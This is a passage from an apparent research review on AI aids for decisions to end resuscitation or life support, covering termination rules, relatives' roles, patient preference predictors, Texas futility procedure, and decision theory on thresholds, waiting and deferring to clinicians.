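The wording of the advice also matters. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, whether to respond to mental health emergencies by sending medical help or calling the police. A model biased against Black and Muslim men swayed both clinicians and laypeople when it recommended an action. When it only flagged a risk of violence, participants mostly kept to the unbiased judgments they had made without it. By analogy, a doctor might find it easier to disagree with "low chance of recovery" than with "stop", though a percentage close to zero may influence the doctor much as an instruction would.

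Researchers could run such an experiment on stopping decisions without risk to anyone. They could show doctors the early records of patients who later woke up, along with a recommendation to withdraw life support. The share of doctors who agreed to withdraw it would directly measure how well human review protects such patients.

### Advice to end resuscitation

The published reviews contain no trial in which AI advised a team to end resuscitation. Silva and colleagues collected six studies of AI for use during CPR, in which the AI classified heart rhythms or predicted whether a shock would work or the heart would restart. Their search ended in June 2025, so it would have missed any later trial.

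Nobody therefore knows whether crews would trust a trained model more than a fixed rule, or whether using a model would lead them to stop earlier. The universal rule has three criteria, so a paramedic can see why it recommends stopping and can point out when one of them does not fit the patient. A probability from a model with many inputs is harder to dispute. The vignette experiments suggest that adding an explanation would help only a little.

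The Stanford method is one way to measure the effect of an aid already in use. If an aid recommended stopping whenever the estimated chance of survival fell below 1%, researchers could compare patients just below that line with patients just above it. Without the recommendation, both groups would have nearly the same chance of survival, so a sharp drop in survival below the line would mean that the recommendation had caused deaths. But detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with the usual 80% power would take about 4,700 patients on each side, all close to the line. By the time the result was clear, about 23 of the patients below the line would have died because of the advice.

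A trial of software that advises crews to continue would carry less risk than a trial of software that advises them to stop. The software could stay silent until a crew was about to stop, then warn them if the patient resembled past survivors. Its mistakes would prolong some futile attempts. Researchers could learn how often crews had been about to stop too early by tracking what happened to patients whose treatment continued because of a warning.

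## Interviews, surveys and disputes: patients and families

When someone's heart has stopped, the family has to ask what will happen if treatment continues and whether the patient would want it given that prospect. Stopping rules and most AI models address only the first question. Even a perfect forecast of severe disability would leave the second open, because some people would accept life with that disability and others would refuse it.

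People decide whether they want CPR partly by how likely they think they are to survive it. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older adults in Switzerland who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* describes a survey in which the expected chance of survival was the best predictor of wanting resuscitation. Hunziker, one of the researchers, thinks many people would decide against it if they knew the real odds. A recorded wish for CPR may therefore rest on an overestimate of survival, and a model trained on such wishes would learn the same error.

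### What relatives at the scene know and need

*Relatives' experiences of unsuccessful out-of-hospital cardiopulmonary resuscitation attempts* (Huxley, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail the PROTECTeD interviews with 14 relatives, who were invited at least three months after the death. The relatives described noise and chaos, and many had since had symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. They wanted the crew to tell them what was happening. They could also tell the crew what the patient would have wanted, which is not a criterion in any of the stopping rules.

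As noted earlier, the relatives had mixed feelings about long resuscitation attempts. Huxley and colleagues advise crews to keep talking with the people present so that what relatives know can inform the decision. But a relative's account reflects more than the patient's wishes. Griffiths and colleagues found that relatives' and paramedics' views of the patient's best interests both depended partly on assumptions about age and quality of life.

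All 14 interviewees had lost someone. Smyth and colleagues report that three survivors contacted the university, but none agreed to an interview. The family of someone who recovered after a long attempt might feel very differently about its length.

Relatives may not volunteer what they know. In the Danish paper *A qualitative study of the experiences of relatives*, the wife of a 78-year-old man recalled that if she had been thinking clearly she might have told the crew to stop, because he would not have wanted to end up in a nursing home with severe brain damage. Instead she watched "in a paralyzed state," so a crew that waited for her to object would not have learned his wishes.

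Letting relatives watch CPR seems to help them. *Bystanders and Close Ones in Unsuccessful Resuscitation* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which relatives who had the chance to witness CPR reported fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress 90 days later. *Family Presence during Resuscitation* drew its 30 interviewees from a French trial in which the presence of relatives did not increase stress among staff. Taking the patient to hospital with CPR under way can be hard on relatives. In *Relatives' Experiences of Circulatory Death Following Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a Swedish study of such cases, 13 bereaved relatives described swinging between hope and despair.

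### When a family's request changes the decision

Relatives influence when CPR stops. Milling et al. found that the wishes and emotions of bystanders affected crews' decisions, and family distress was one of the reasons Ontario crews gave for overriding the rule. It is unknown whether such requests have saved anyone. No patients survived after the Ontario overrides, and four survived after those in Detroit, but the published results do not link their survival to a family's request.

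A family's distress is a poor guide to the patient's prognosis, so patients whose families plead for more treatment probably survive about as often as other patients for whom the rule recommends stopping. For the universal rule, that rate is about 1.7% when overall survival is 8%. Among 100 such patients, one or two would be expected to survive, but there would be about an 18% chance that none did. Small studies in which every override ended in death therefore do not show that families' requests are useless. Some relatives also know facts relevant to survival, such as when the patient collapsed, and the universal rule does not use these unless the crew saw the arrest.

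Families also ask crews to stop, or not to start. Milling et al. include a Canadian study of technicians who met patients with do-not-resuscitate orders in a system that required resuscitation anyway. For these patients, survival is the wrong measure of success. Counting missed survivors assumes that each wanted to be resuscitated, which cannot be confirmed from any of the registries used to test stopping rules.

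### How accurately relatives predict a patient's wishes

In intensive care there is more time to ask, but the patient is usually unconscious, so a surrogate decides. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows what the patient would have chosen, the usual standard is the patient's best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, notes that most people never write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want. Directives that do exist often don't fit the situation.

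Researchers use imaginary cases to test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, because an unconscious patient cannot say whether the surrogate is right. Patients say what they would want in a given case, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and surrogates separately guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the cases involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

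Surrogates are often wrong about what patients want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) puts their error rate at between a third and a half. It also calls them no better than chance, but for a yes-or-no question that is true only if the error rate is a half. The studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* are a little more favorable, with a median agreement of 71%. In one of those studies, accuracy among 60 pairs ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario.

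Conversation seems to help surrogates predict what patients want. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs from the same list, surrogates were right 67% of the time on average, and those who had already discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate. In the study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. The first result may partly reflect the kind of families who have such conversations, but the second suggests that listening itself makes a difference.

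Prince and colleagues cite a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences over time, so even a surrogate who remembered exactly what the patient once said would sometimes be wrong about what the patient wants now.

### A model that predicts whether someone wants CPR

Relatives guess wrong so often that a model might do better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the first working test of this idea for CPR. It used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart stopped. The first model used demographic facts such as age and sex, the second used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added personal preferences and values.

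All three models predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did. The best was right 70.6% of the time in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on four-fifths of the data and test it on the rest. According to the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, partners were right about 58% of the time and even the demographic model more than 60%. Many partners answered "don't know." If the researchers counted those answers as errors, part of the model's lead comes from partners admitting they were unsure, which would be useful information in a real emergency.

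Relying on a model that is 70.6% accurate could deny CPR to many people who want it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people want CPR and that the model is equally accurate for those who want it and those who don't. It would wrongly predict refusal for 176 of the 600, and 38% of all its predictions of refusal would be wrong. Assuming that everyone wants CPR would be less accurate, at 60%, but would deny it to nobody who wanted it.

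If crews withheld CPR whenever this model predicted refusal, they would also lose 29% of the people who wanted CPR and could have survived. The universal rule would lose about 12.5% of survivors. The 600 and the equal accuracy are assumptions, but any model with similar overall accuracy makes many errors of one kind or the other, and readers can't tell which kind from the overall figure.

The model's score also measures agreement with what people said in a survey, not with what they would want when the decision had to be made. If three in ten people later changed their answer, whether or not it had been predicted correctly, the model's accuracy would fall from 70.6% to about 58%, and partners' from 58% to about 53%. The study also does not show how the models would perform outside Switzerland.

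### The case for AI surrogates

Researchers first suggested statistical predictors of this kind in 2007. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who in 2014 argued for large surveys linking people's characteristics to their treatment preferences. The model would then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would probably choose.

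Such a tool would be most useful for patients with no one to speak for them, because otherwise a doctor who has never met them would have to decide. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that, as populations change, hospitals may be less able to rely on caregivers who know a patient's preferences well. For other patients, the tool could correct a relative's mistaken guess and ease the relative's burden. Prince and colleagues add that surrogates and clinicians already make these predictions, often inaccurately, so a model should be compared with them.

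A patient may want CPR even if most people of the same age and sex do not. A model that predicts preferences from those of similar people would be wrong about such patients, and following it would override their wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, which is a language model trained on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and other writing.

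### The case against

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that training a model on the patient's writing does not solve the problem. If the writing contains a clear statement about life support, doctors and relatives would do better to read it themselves, because training removes the date, the context and whether the patient was joking. If it contains no such statement, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general text it learned from, so its answer rests on other people's views even though it may sound like the patient.

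She considers the second case worse than an openly statistical predictor, because nobody can tell from the answer whether it came from the patient's own words. Other critics she cites found that different prompts can produce different answers, and that the data leave out the tone of voice and gestures through which people often express what they want. Defenders of the P4 point to a study in which language models inferred people's preferences correctly 84% of the time. But those models were given a full interview with the person, which is different from training on years of scattered messages.

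Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with date, source and context, sorted by whether they favor the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them. This design seems safer, though her two cases leave out a third, in which the patient wrote many small things that point weakly the same way. A model might combine such clues better than a grieving relative could, but nobody could check whether it had without the patient's answer.

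Training data can also be unfair in ways that personal data would only partly correct. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often document the preferences of marginalized patients poorly. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on these orders would predict that such patients want CPR, but it could not distinguish those who truly wanted it from those who had never had a conversation about it that they trusted.

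More data may not solve the problem of predicting patients' wishes. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticizes the race toward more complex models and the assumption that they will come closer to patients' unknown wishes. In the Swiss study, personal values raised accuracy somewhat, but Code & Cure reports that demographic facts still influenced the predictions most.

A project at the National University of Singapore is building a P4 that learns from structured scenarios in which people weigh priorities such as longer life, comfort and independence. This gives the model relevant evidence, which partly answers Marchegiani's objection. But it works only for people who take part while they are well, and many of them could also write an advance directive. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest another use, in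 which the predicted preference helps people judge the patient's best interests. Prince and colleagues would similarly let a predicted wish inform a decision without determining it, especially if the model predicts that the patient would want to limit life support.

These methods would not help a paramedic much. A crew doesn't have time to search someone's messages. A demographic prediction is fast enough, but it is the kind most open to the objection that it treats a person as an average.

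### When families and doctors disagree

A patient's wishes do not by themselves determine what treatment doctors must provide. Families sometimes want treatment that doctors call futile, or want to stop treatment that doctors continue. Prince and colleagues describe families who keep asking for treatment because of unrealistic expectations of recovery, religious reasons, or the guilt they would feel about ending a life.

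"Futile" can mean that the chance of benefit is too small, or that the life the patient would have is not worth the treatment. Doctors also sometimes tell families that a treatment is futile when the real reason for not giving it is its cost. Julian Savulescu has argued that a patient can reasonably want to take even a tiny chance if the alternative is certain death.

Legal systems differ on who makes the final decision. Prince and colleagues report that doctors in Canada may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment alone, and that the decision ultimately rests with the surrogate or an independent board. Texas allows doctors to withdraw it over a family's objection if they follow a set procedure.

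### The Texas procedure

Under the Texas Advance Directives Act, a hospital ethics or medical committee reviews the case if a doctor refuses a request to stop life-sustaining treatment or considers requested treatment medically inappropriate. The hospital must continue the treatment during the review, according to the explanation for families in Section 166.052 of the Texas Health and Safety Code. The review therefore prolongs treatment for families who want it stopped.

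House Bill 3162, in force since September 2023, changed each step. It lengthened the family's notice of the committee meeting from 48 hours to seven days, according to the Texas Hospital Association, although the family can agree to an earlier meeting. The family may attend and, under the enacted text (Texas Legislature, *TX HB3162*), may argue that the patient's disability is irrelevant to whether the treatment is appropriate. The committee must give them a written decision that includes its reasoning and the patient's main medical conditions.

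According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life. It must also ask whether treatment would only prolong the natural process of dying. The ban on judging quality of life would limit the use of most AI models for patients in a coma. Many of these models count survival with severe disability as a poor outcome, so a committee that relied on their predictions would in effect be judging quality of life. A model that predicted only survival would fit the law better.

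If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must keep treating the patient while it looks for another facility willing to take over. The amendment lengthened this period from 10 days to 25. If no facility accepts the patient in that time, the hospital may withdraw treatment.

Together, the notice and the waiting period usually give the patient about a month. In the temperature-control trial described earlier, the last recorded awakening after cardiac arrest came on day 22, so the delay leaves time for most late awakenings. Patients whose families agree to withdrawal do not get this delay, although doctors may have given those families the same prognosis.

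Little is known about the results of the procedure. According to the Texas Legislature's 2019 analysis of an earlier proposal, nobody was collecting data on the procedure's use. Some hospitals had told families that they could attend the meeting but not speak. Hospitals must now report their cases, and the state publishes totals every year. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, these include the number of notices, meetings, and patients from whom hospitals withheld or withdrew treatment after the waiting period. The Texas Health and Safety Code also requires a breakdown by sex, race, age and insurance, but holds the figures over if the state receives fewer than 10 reports. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) covers the first steps in setting up this system.

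The totals can show whether hospitals overrule some groups of families more often than others, but not whether the committees were right, because of the self-fulfilling prophecy. The best evidence on that would come from patients whom another hospital accepted, if the state tracked their outcomes.

### Whether AI could settle a dispute about futility

Prince and colleagues consider what AI could contribute under each meaning of futility. They don't try to decide which is correct, because hospitals already use all of them.

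| Basis for ending treatment | What AI could provide | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of benefit | A prognosis for this patient | How small a chance is too small |
| Poor quality of life | A prediction of what the patient would want | How much weight a predicted wish deserves |
| Cost or scarcity | Estimates of cost and benefit, or a ranking of patients | What a fair distribution is |
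| A fair procedure | A list of points of agreement and dispute, or a comparison with local public opinion | Which disagreements are reasonable |

The list of points of agreement and dispute is the most modest proposal and probably the most useful. A tool could separate factual errors, such as a family's belief that most patients wake up, from a real conflict of values, and show where doctors had overstated their certainty. *Family Winner*, mediation software designed for divorces, goes further. It has each side rank what it wants and then searches for a trade. This is a poor model for disputes over life support because the two sides have nothing comparable to exchange.

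Prince and colleagues insist that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility and that AI must be at least as accurate as the people it assists. Accuracy is hard to check for prognosis because so many outcomes are indeterminate. They suggest giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, but when Schoeffer and colleagues tested a similar reweighting, it barely changed the predictions.

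A model could also add a third opinion to a two-sided dispute. Prince and colleagues think it might still help the sides agree, but the family could commission a model of its own. Schoeffer and colleagues' models were about equally accurate on patients whose outcomes were known, but they sometimes disagreed sharply about the same patient, so each side might find a model that supported it.

The models' lack of transparency matters more here than in most of medicine, because families' distrust of doctors' reasons often causes these disputes. Prince and colleagues reply that doctors cannot always explain their judgments either, and that a more accurate prediction may be worth some loss of transparency. That reply is weaker for patients in a coma, for whom the models' accuracy has not been established.

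### Whether people would accept such advice

Evidence on whether patients and families would accept preference predictors is limited. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, recruited through four US hospitals and medical centers. Twenty-one supported the idea of a preference predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. The study cites earlier research in which patients strongly supported such tools.

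Despite their support for the tool, the surrogates wanted to control how doctors used its prediction, and many thought that the surrogate, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine the treatment. This conflicts with substituted judgment, under which the surrogate should carry out the patient's wishes. If patients wanted the predictor to correct their relatives and the relatives wanted the power to ignore it, a hospital would have to choose between them. Prince and colleagues argue that if patients prefer to have a relative decide, even knowing that the relative is less accurate, respect for autonomy may rule out relying on AI alone.

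Many clinicians interviewed at one university hospital would also consider AI support for decisions about do-not-resuscitate orders. Staff there described making these decisions under time pressure and without knowing enough about what patients wanted. Interviews with small groups cannot show how common these views are, and the public surveys described above asked about CPR, not AI advice.

The surrogates mainly feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. The first fear has some basis, because doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when the real reason for withholding it is its cost. A family that had heard such an explanation before would have good reason to ask who chose the model and who paid for it.

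## Decision theory: stop, wait or hand the decision to a person

Families who suspect that "futile" means "too expensive" want to know how low the chance of survival must be before it is right to stop. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, cannot supply that number, but it can show which judgments a given number depends on, and what changes when a decision is irreversible or someone else could make it.

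### When stopping beats continuing

Take a crew deciding whether to go on with CPR. Let p be the patient's chance of surviving if they continue, V the value of that survival, and C the cost of continuing. On average, continuing gains p × V and costs C, so the crew should stop only if

p × V < C, or equivalently p < C ÷ V.

The threshold is C ÷ V. A threshold of 1% means that saving one life is worth 100 continued attempts. At 5% it is worth 20, and at 0.1% it is worth 1,000.

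The formula doesn't require a price on life, because C and V only need to be in the same unit. For example, one can ask how many extra attempts a society should accept to save one more person. C includes the harm to the patient, the danger to the crew in a moving ambulance, and the time other patients lose. It also includes harm to relatives, since a futile resuscitation can keep them from saying goodbye, as *Adult "termination-of-resuscitation" (TOR)-criteria may not be suitable for children* points out.

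In the figures that Smyth and colleagues use, a patient who dies after transport costs about £396 more than one who dies at the scene. If money were the only reason to stop, a 1% threshold would value a life at about £39,600. Few people would accept that, so a defender of 1% must believe that the other drawbacks of continuing are much larger than the financial cost.

V also differs between patients. Someone who would find life with severe brain damage unacceptable puts less value on the most likely kind of survival, so the right threshold for that person is higher. An aid with one built-in threshold applies the same values to every patient, including those who don't share them.

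### Where the 1% threshold comes from

Smyth and colleagues trace the 1% figure to a 1990 paper by Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, who proposed that doctors could call a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. But by the rule of three, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

The case for a limit of this kind is based on the harm to the 99 patients who gain nothing. CPR can break ribs and fill a person's last minutes with invasive treatment, and doctors would not prescribe a drug that helped one patient in 100 and badly hurt the rest. But the comparison is weak, because a patient who refuses a drug usually goes on living, while someone whose heart has stopped will die without CPR.

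The European Resuscitation Council was more cautious than Smyth and colleagues' summary suggests. In *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines for Resuscitation 2015* (2015), it wrote, citing others, that "it has been argued" that success rates under 1% still justify the effort. In the same passage it called CPR pointless when there is no chance of survival or an acceptable quality of life, but admitted that "no chance" is very difficult to define. The guideline is evidence that the 1% figure is disputed, but not that the Council rejected it.

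Other critics object to having a number at all. In 1999, AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, summarized an ethics council's view that a 1% cut-off ignores a patient's other illnesses and mental function. The council thought futility could not be defined objectively and recommended a fair process for settling disputes. The Catholic Health Association's *Physicians Should Not Be Allowed To Refuse to Treat* argues that almost all such disputes are about whether a treatment's effect is worth having, and very few are about whether the treatment will have that effect. If that is right, better prediction would settle few of them. The cut-off also varies, and *Futile Care; Concept Analysis Based on a Hybrid Model* records a definition that sets it at a 5% chance of survival.

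The meaning of the 1% limit has also changed. In 1990 it applied to the chance that a treatment would work for patients like the one being treated. Smyth and colleagues describe a later argument that turns it into a required specificity of 99%, which is much stricter. At 8% survival, a rule with that specificity and the universal rule's sensitivity would wrongly recommend stopping for 0.8 survivors per 1,000 patients. Those errors would be only 0.14% of its stop recommendations, about one-seventh of the original limit.

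### What the threshold implies for existing rules

The threshold allows stopping rules to be compared with continuing treatment for everyone. At 1%, each missed survivor counts as a loss of 100 and each patient whose treatment continues counts as a loss of 1, so continuing for all of 1,000 patients gives a total loss of 1,000. The table applies these weights to the pooled results from Smyth and colleagues at 8% survival.

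| Policy | Missed survivors | Patients who continue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Petrie | 1 | 806 | 906 |
| Marsden | 3 | 610 | 910 |
| Shibahashi 1 | 3 | 731 | 1,031 |
| Advanced | 3 | 761 | 1,061 |
| Goto 1 | 6 | 568 | 1,168 |
| Universal | 10 | 416 | 1,416 |
| Basic | 18 | 341 | 2,141 |

By the 1% standard, five of the seven rules do worse than no rule. The exceptions, Petrie and Marsden, have each had only two outside tests, and the upper ends of their confidence intervals are six and nine missed survivors per 1,000. With the same data but a 5% threshold, a missed survivor has a weight of 20, and the universal rule goes from second worst to best, with the lowest weighted total, 616.

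These are averages over everyone for whom a rule recommends stopping. About 1.7% of the universal rule's 584 stop recommendations are wrong, but the 584 may include some people with a 5% chance of survival and many with almost none. The formula applies to the individual patient's chance, so an aid that distinguishes between these patients would be more useful than one that only has a better average.

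### The value of waiting

The formula so far treats the choice as a single decision. But a crew that continues can still stop ten minutes later, and it cannot start again once it has stopped. In the 1970s, economists worked out what this difference is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied projects that might irreversibly damage the environment. They called the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "quasi-option value." According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), a later economist showed that it equals the expected value of the information. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" for investments in 1974.

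Arrow and Fisher acknowledged that the idea applies well beyond the environment. *Metis AI* (2026) applies it to AI systems, which mostly choose whatever has the highest expected value in a single calculation and so give too little weight to keeping options open. It also draws on Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 compared making an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. A small expected gain isn't enough to justify such a commitment, because committing also gives up the chance to respond to new information.

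Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of survival and the threshold is 2%. Under the basic formula, CPR should stop. Suppose also that ten more minutes of CPR would reveal which of two groups the patient is in. In nine cases out of ten the chance of survival turns out to be 0.1%, and in one out of ten it is 9.1%, so the average is still 1%.

If crews stop resuscitation now for 1,000 patients with a 1% chance of survival, all ten who could have survived die. If crews wait ten minutes before deciding, they can stop for the 900 patients with a 0.1% chance of survival and continue for the other 100, losing about one survivor instead of ten.

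Waiting is worth it only if the ten minutes don't cost too much. If q is the share of patients for whom the news is good, p′ their new chance of survival, and w the cost of waiting, then waiting beats stopping now when

q × (p′ × V − C) > w.

With V set at 100 and C at 2, the left side is 0.1 × (9.1 − 2), or 0.71. The ten minutes are therefore justified only if their burden is at most 0.71, a little over a third of C, the burden of continuing to the end. If their burden is half of C, the crew should stop at once, even though that abandons the tenth patient.

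The quality of the news matters just as much:

| What ten more minutes reveal, with a 2% threshold | Most that waiting may cost (survival = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1% becomes 9.1% for one patient in ten and 0.1% for the rest | 0.71 |
| 1% becomes 3% for one in five and 0.5% for the rest | 0.20 |
| 1% becomes 1.5% for half and 0.5% for the other half | 0 |
| 0.1% becomes 0.91% for one in ten and 0.01% for the rest | 0 |

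In the last two rows, no possible result would lift a patient above 2%, so the crew would stop regardless of the result and should not wait for it. The last row also shows why the argument does not lead to endless CPR. For patients who had bad news after the first ten minutes, another equally informative sign could not change the decision, so the crew can stop.

The sign in the first row would have to appear in 91% of the patients who could survive and in only 9% of the others. A returning pulse is that strong a sign, because nearly all survivors in the Ontario studies had one before reaching the ambulance. Carbon dioxide in the breath is another sign that takes time to become useful. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation* (Raffay, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) considers a single reading insufficient, but an adult whose level is still below 10 mmHg after 20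 minutes of CPR has about a 0.5% chance of regaining a pulse. The guidelines advise against relying on carbon dioxide alone.

Economists have since qualified the original argument. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that the prospect of better information is certain to make people more cautious only if their preferences belong to a restricted class. This qualification matters less in resuscitation, because later information can help a team that is still treating the patient but not one that has stopped, so it can only add to the value of continuing. Whether it adds enough to justify continuing depends on the drawbacks of doing so. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) also weighs the ongoing cost of keeping an option open against the benefit of delay.

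That work also describes why people in markets often wait too long. Others can learn from whoever acts first, so each person prefers to let someone else go first. In resuscitation, by contrast, teams will tend to stop earlier than would be best for learning, because only a team that continues learns whether the patient could have lived, and the benefit goes to future patients. This justifies recording what happens whenever a team does continue, but not prolonging treatment against a patient's interests.

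### Time-limited trials of intensive care

In intensive care, doctors can put the value of waiting into practice with a time-limited trial. The team and the family agree to continue full treatment for a set period and decide in advance which findings would lead them to go on or stop. The one-week option in the Dutch study of doctors' choices was a trial of this kind.

None of the Korean and Italian patients with two or more bad signs recovered well, so further waiting is unlikely to change the decision once a repeat test has confirmed such signs. But about four in ten of the German patients with at most one bad sign did recover well, so waiting is very valuable for patients like them.

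The length of the trial should depend on when new information will arrive. A fixed 72-hour trial would have ended too soon for the patients in Seoul who woke late, and in the German cohort the tests became more reliable in the second week. An AI aid could estimate when the next test is most likely to change the decision and recommend continuing treatment until then.

Waiting in intensive care can remove an option as well as preserve one, which is rare during CPR. A patient who starts to breathe without the ventilator may survive in a condition they would have refused, and withdrawing the ventilator would no longer let them die. For such a patient, stopping too early and waiting too long are both irreversible errors. The option-value argument for waiting is therefore strongest when the patient would have accepted severe disability, and weakest when there is good evidence that they would not.

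During CPR, the nearest thing to a time-limited trial is the 20-minute rule in European guidelines. Raffay and colleagues advise that crews may consider stopping after 20 minutes of advanced treatment if the heart has shown no electrical activity in that time, there is no reversible cause, and nothing else about the patient suggests continuing. The 2015 guideline placed the decision about transport earlier, at around ten minutes, because a patient who needs treatment only a hospital can give loses time by waiting at the scene.

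### Handing the decision to a person

An aid that is unsure can also decline to answer. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, analyzed this "reject option" in papers from 1957 and 1970. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty of d. The machine should decline whenever its probability of being wrong is greater than d. If d is 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

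*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) places Chow's rule at the start of a line of research that leads to learning to defer. A fixed price for declining makes sense if all the machine needs to know is that someone else will deal with the case. It leaves out how well that person will do. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains, researchers on learning to defer usually model the performance of the human expert who takes over. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 to make the person and the machine more accurate and fairer together, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave it a firmer statistical basis in 2020. The aid should defer on a patient with features x when

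E[loss of the person | x] + c < E[loss of the model | x],

where E stands for the average over patients like this one and c is the cost of asking.

If 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of survival, and a missed survivor again counts as a loss of 100 and a continued attempt as 1, the average loss is 1 per patient whether an aid with no other information recommends stopping or continuing. If an experienced paramedic at the bedside would keep treating nine of the ten who could survive and 198 of the other 990, the loss would be 100 for the missed survivor and 207 for the continued attempts, or about 0.31 per patient. Deferring to the paramedic would then be worthwhile if asking added a loss of less than 0.69 per patient. If the paramedic could not tell the patients apart, the loss from the decisions would stay at 1 per patient, and asking would only add to it.

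Recent work has questioned two simplifications in this formula, the first being that the machine has to hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case where a model sees a patient's vital signs, an expert takes an oral medical history, and the correct answer depends on both. If the four possible answers are equally likely, the model and the expert are each right half the time on their own, and choosing between them does no better. Asking the expert for the missing fact and combining it with the vital signs gives the right answer every time. A resuscitation aid could likewise ask a relative what time the patient collapsed, which would take a few seconds.

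The other simplification is that the penalty for asking a person stays constant. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred questions join a queue for a limited number of experts, so the penalty rises with the length of the queue. A doctor who advises ambulance crews by phone is one such expert. An uncomfortable consequence is that two patients in the same condition could get different advice on a quiet night and a busy one.

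Systems can also defer too rarely. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns of systems that keep answering when the underlying model is unreliable, and advises developers to test for this before they choose a deferral rate.

### Why the formula fails here

To use the formula, developers need to know how often the model and the person are each wrong. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the usual training data as cases with the correct answers and the experts' predictions. For a patient whose treatment stopped, nobody knows the correct answer.

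The missing answers also make the person look better than the model. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients in a coma had a bad sign, and 100 of them could have recovered. Doctors withdrew life support from 800 patients, including 80 who could have recovered. Suppose developers compare those doctors with an aid that recommends continuing for everyone, using the same penalties as before.

| | Missed survivors | Patients who continue | Loss per patient |
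|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, in truth | 80 | 200 | 8.2 |
| Doctors, according to the records | 0 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Aid that always recommends continuing, in truth and on record | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

All 800 patients died after doctors withdrew treatment, so the records contain no sign that any of those decisions was wrong. A system trained on them would defer to the doctors on every patient, because the doctors' recorded loss is a fifth of the aid's, even though their true loss is about eight times the aid's. The more readily doctors withdraw treatment, the lower their recorded loss and the more cases the system sends them.

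Deferring more often does not fix this. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system receives the correct answer each time it defers a question to an expert, and improves as a result. A doctor who takes over a patient and stops treatment provides no such answer, so the system would learn only from patients whom doctors kept treating.

Several recent methods assume that the problem does not arise. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that every training case has a correct label, and acknowledges that missing labels, changes in experts' behavior and unavailable experts would need a different model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) handles expert answers that are missing because they are expensive to collect. But paying for another opinion cannot reveal whether a patient who died after treatment stopped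 would have survived if it had continued. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) cites a 2024 method by Marah Ghoummaid and Uri Shalit for deferral under hidden confounding, where doctors acted on facts missing from the records. That method would help with part of the difficulty in intensive care, but not with the kinds of patients whom doctors almost never keep treating.

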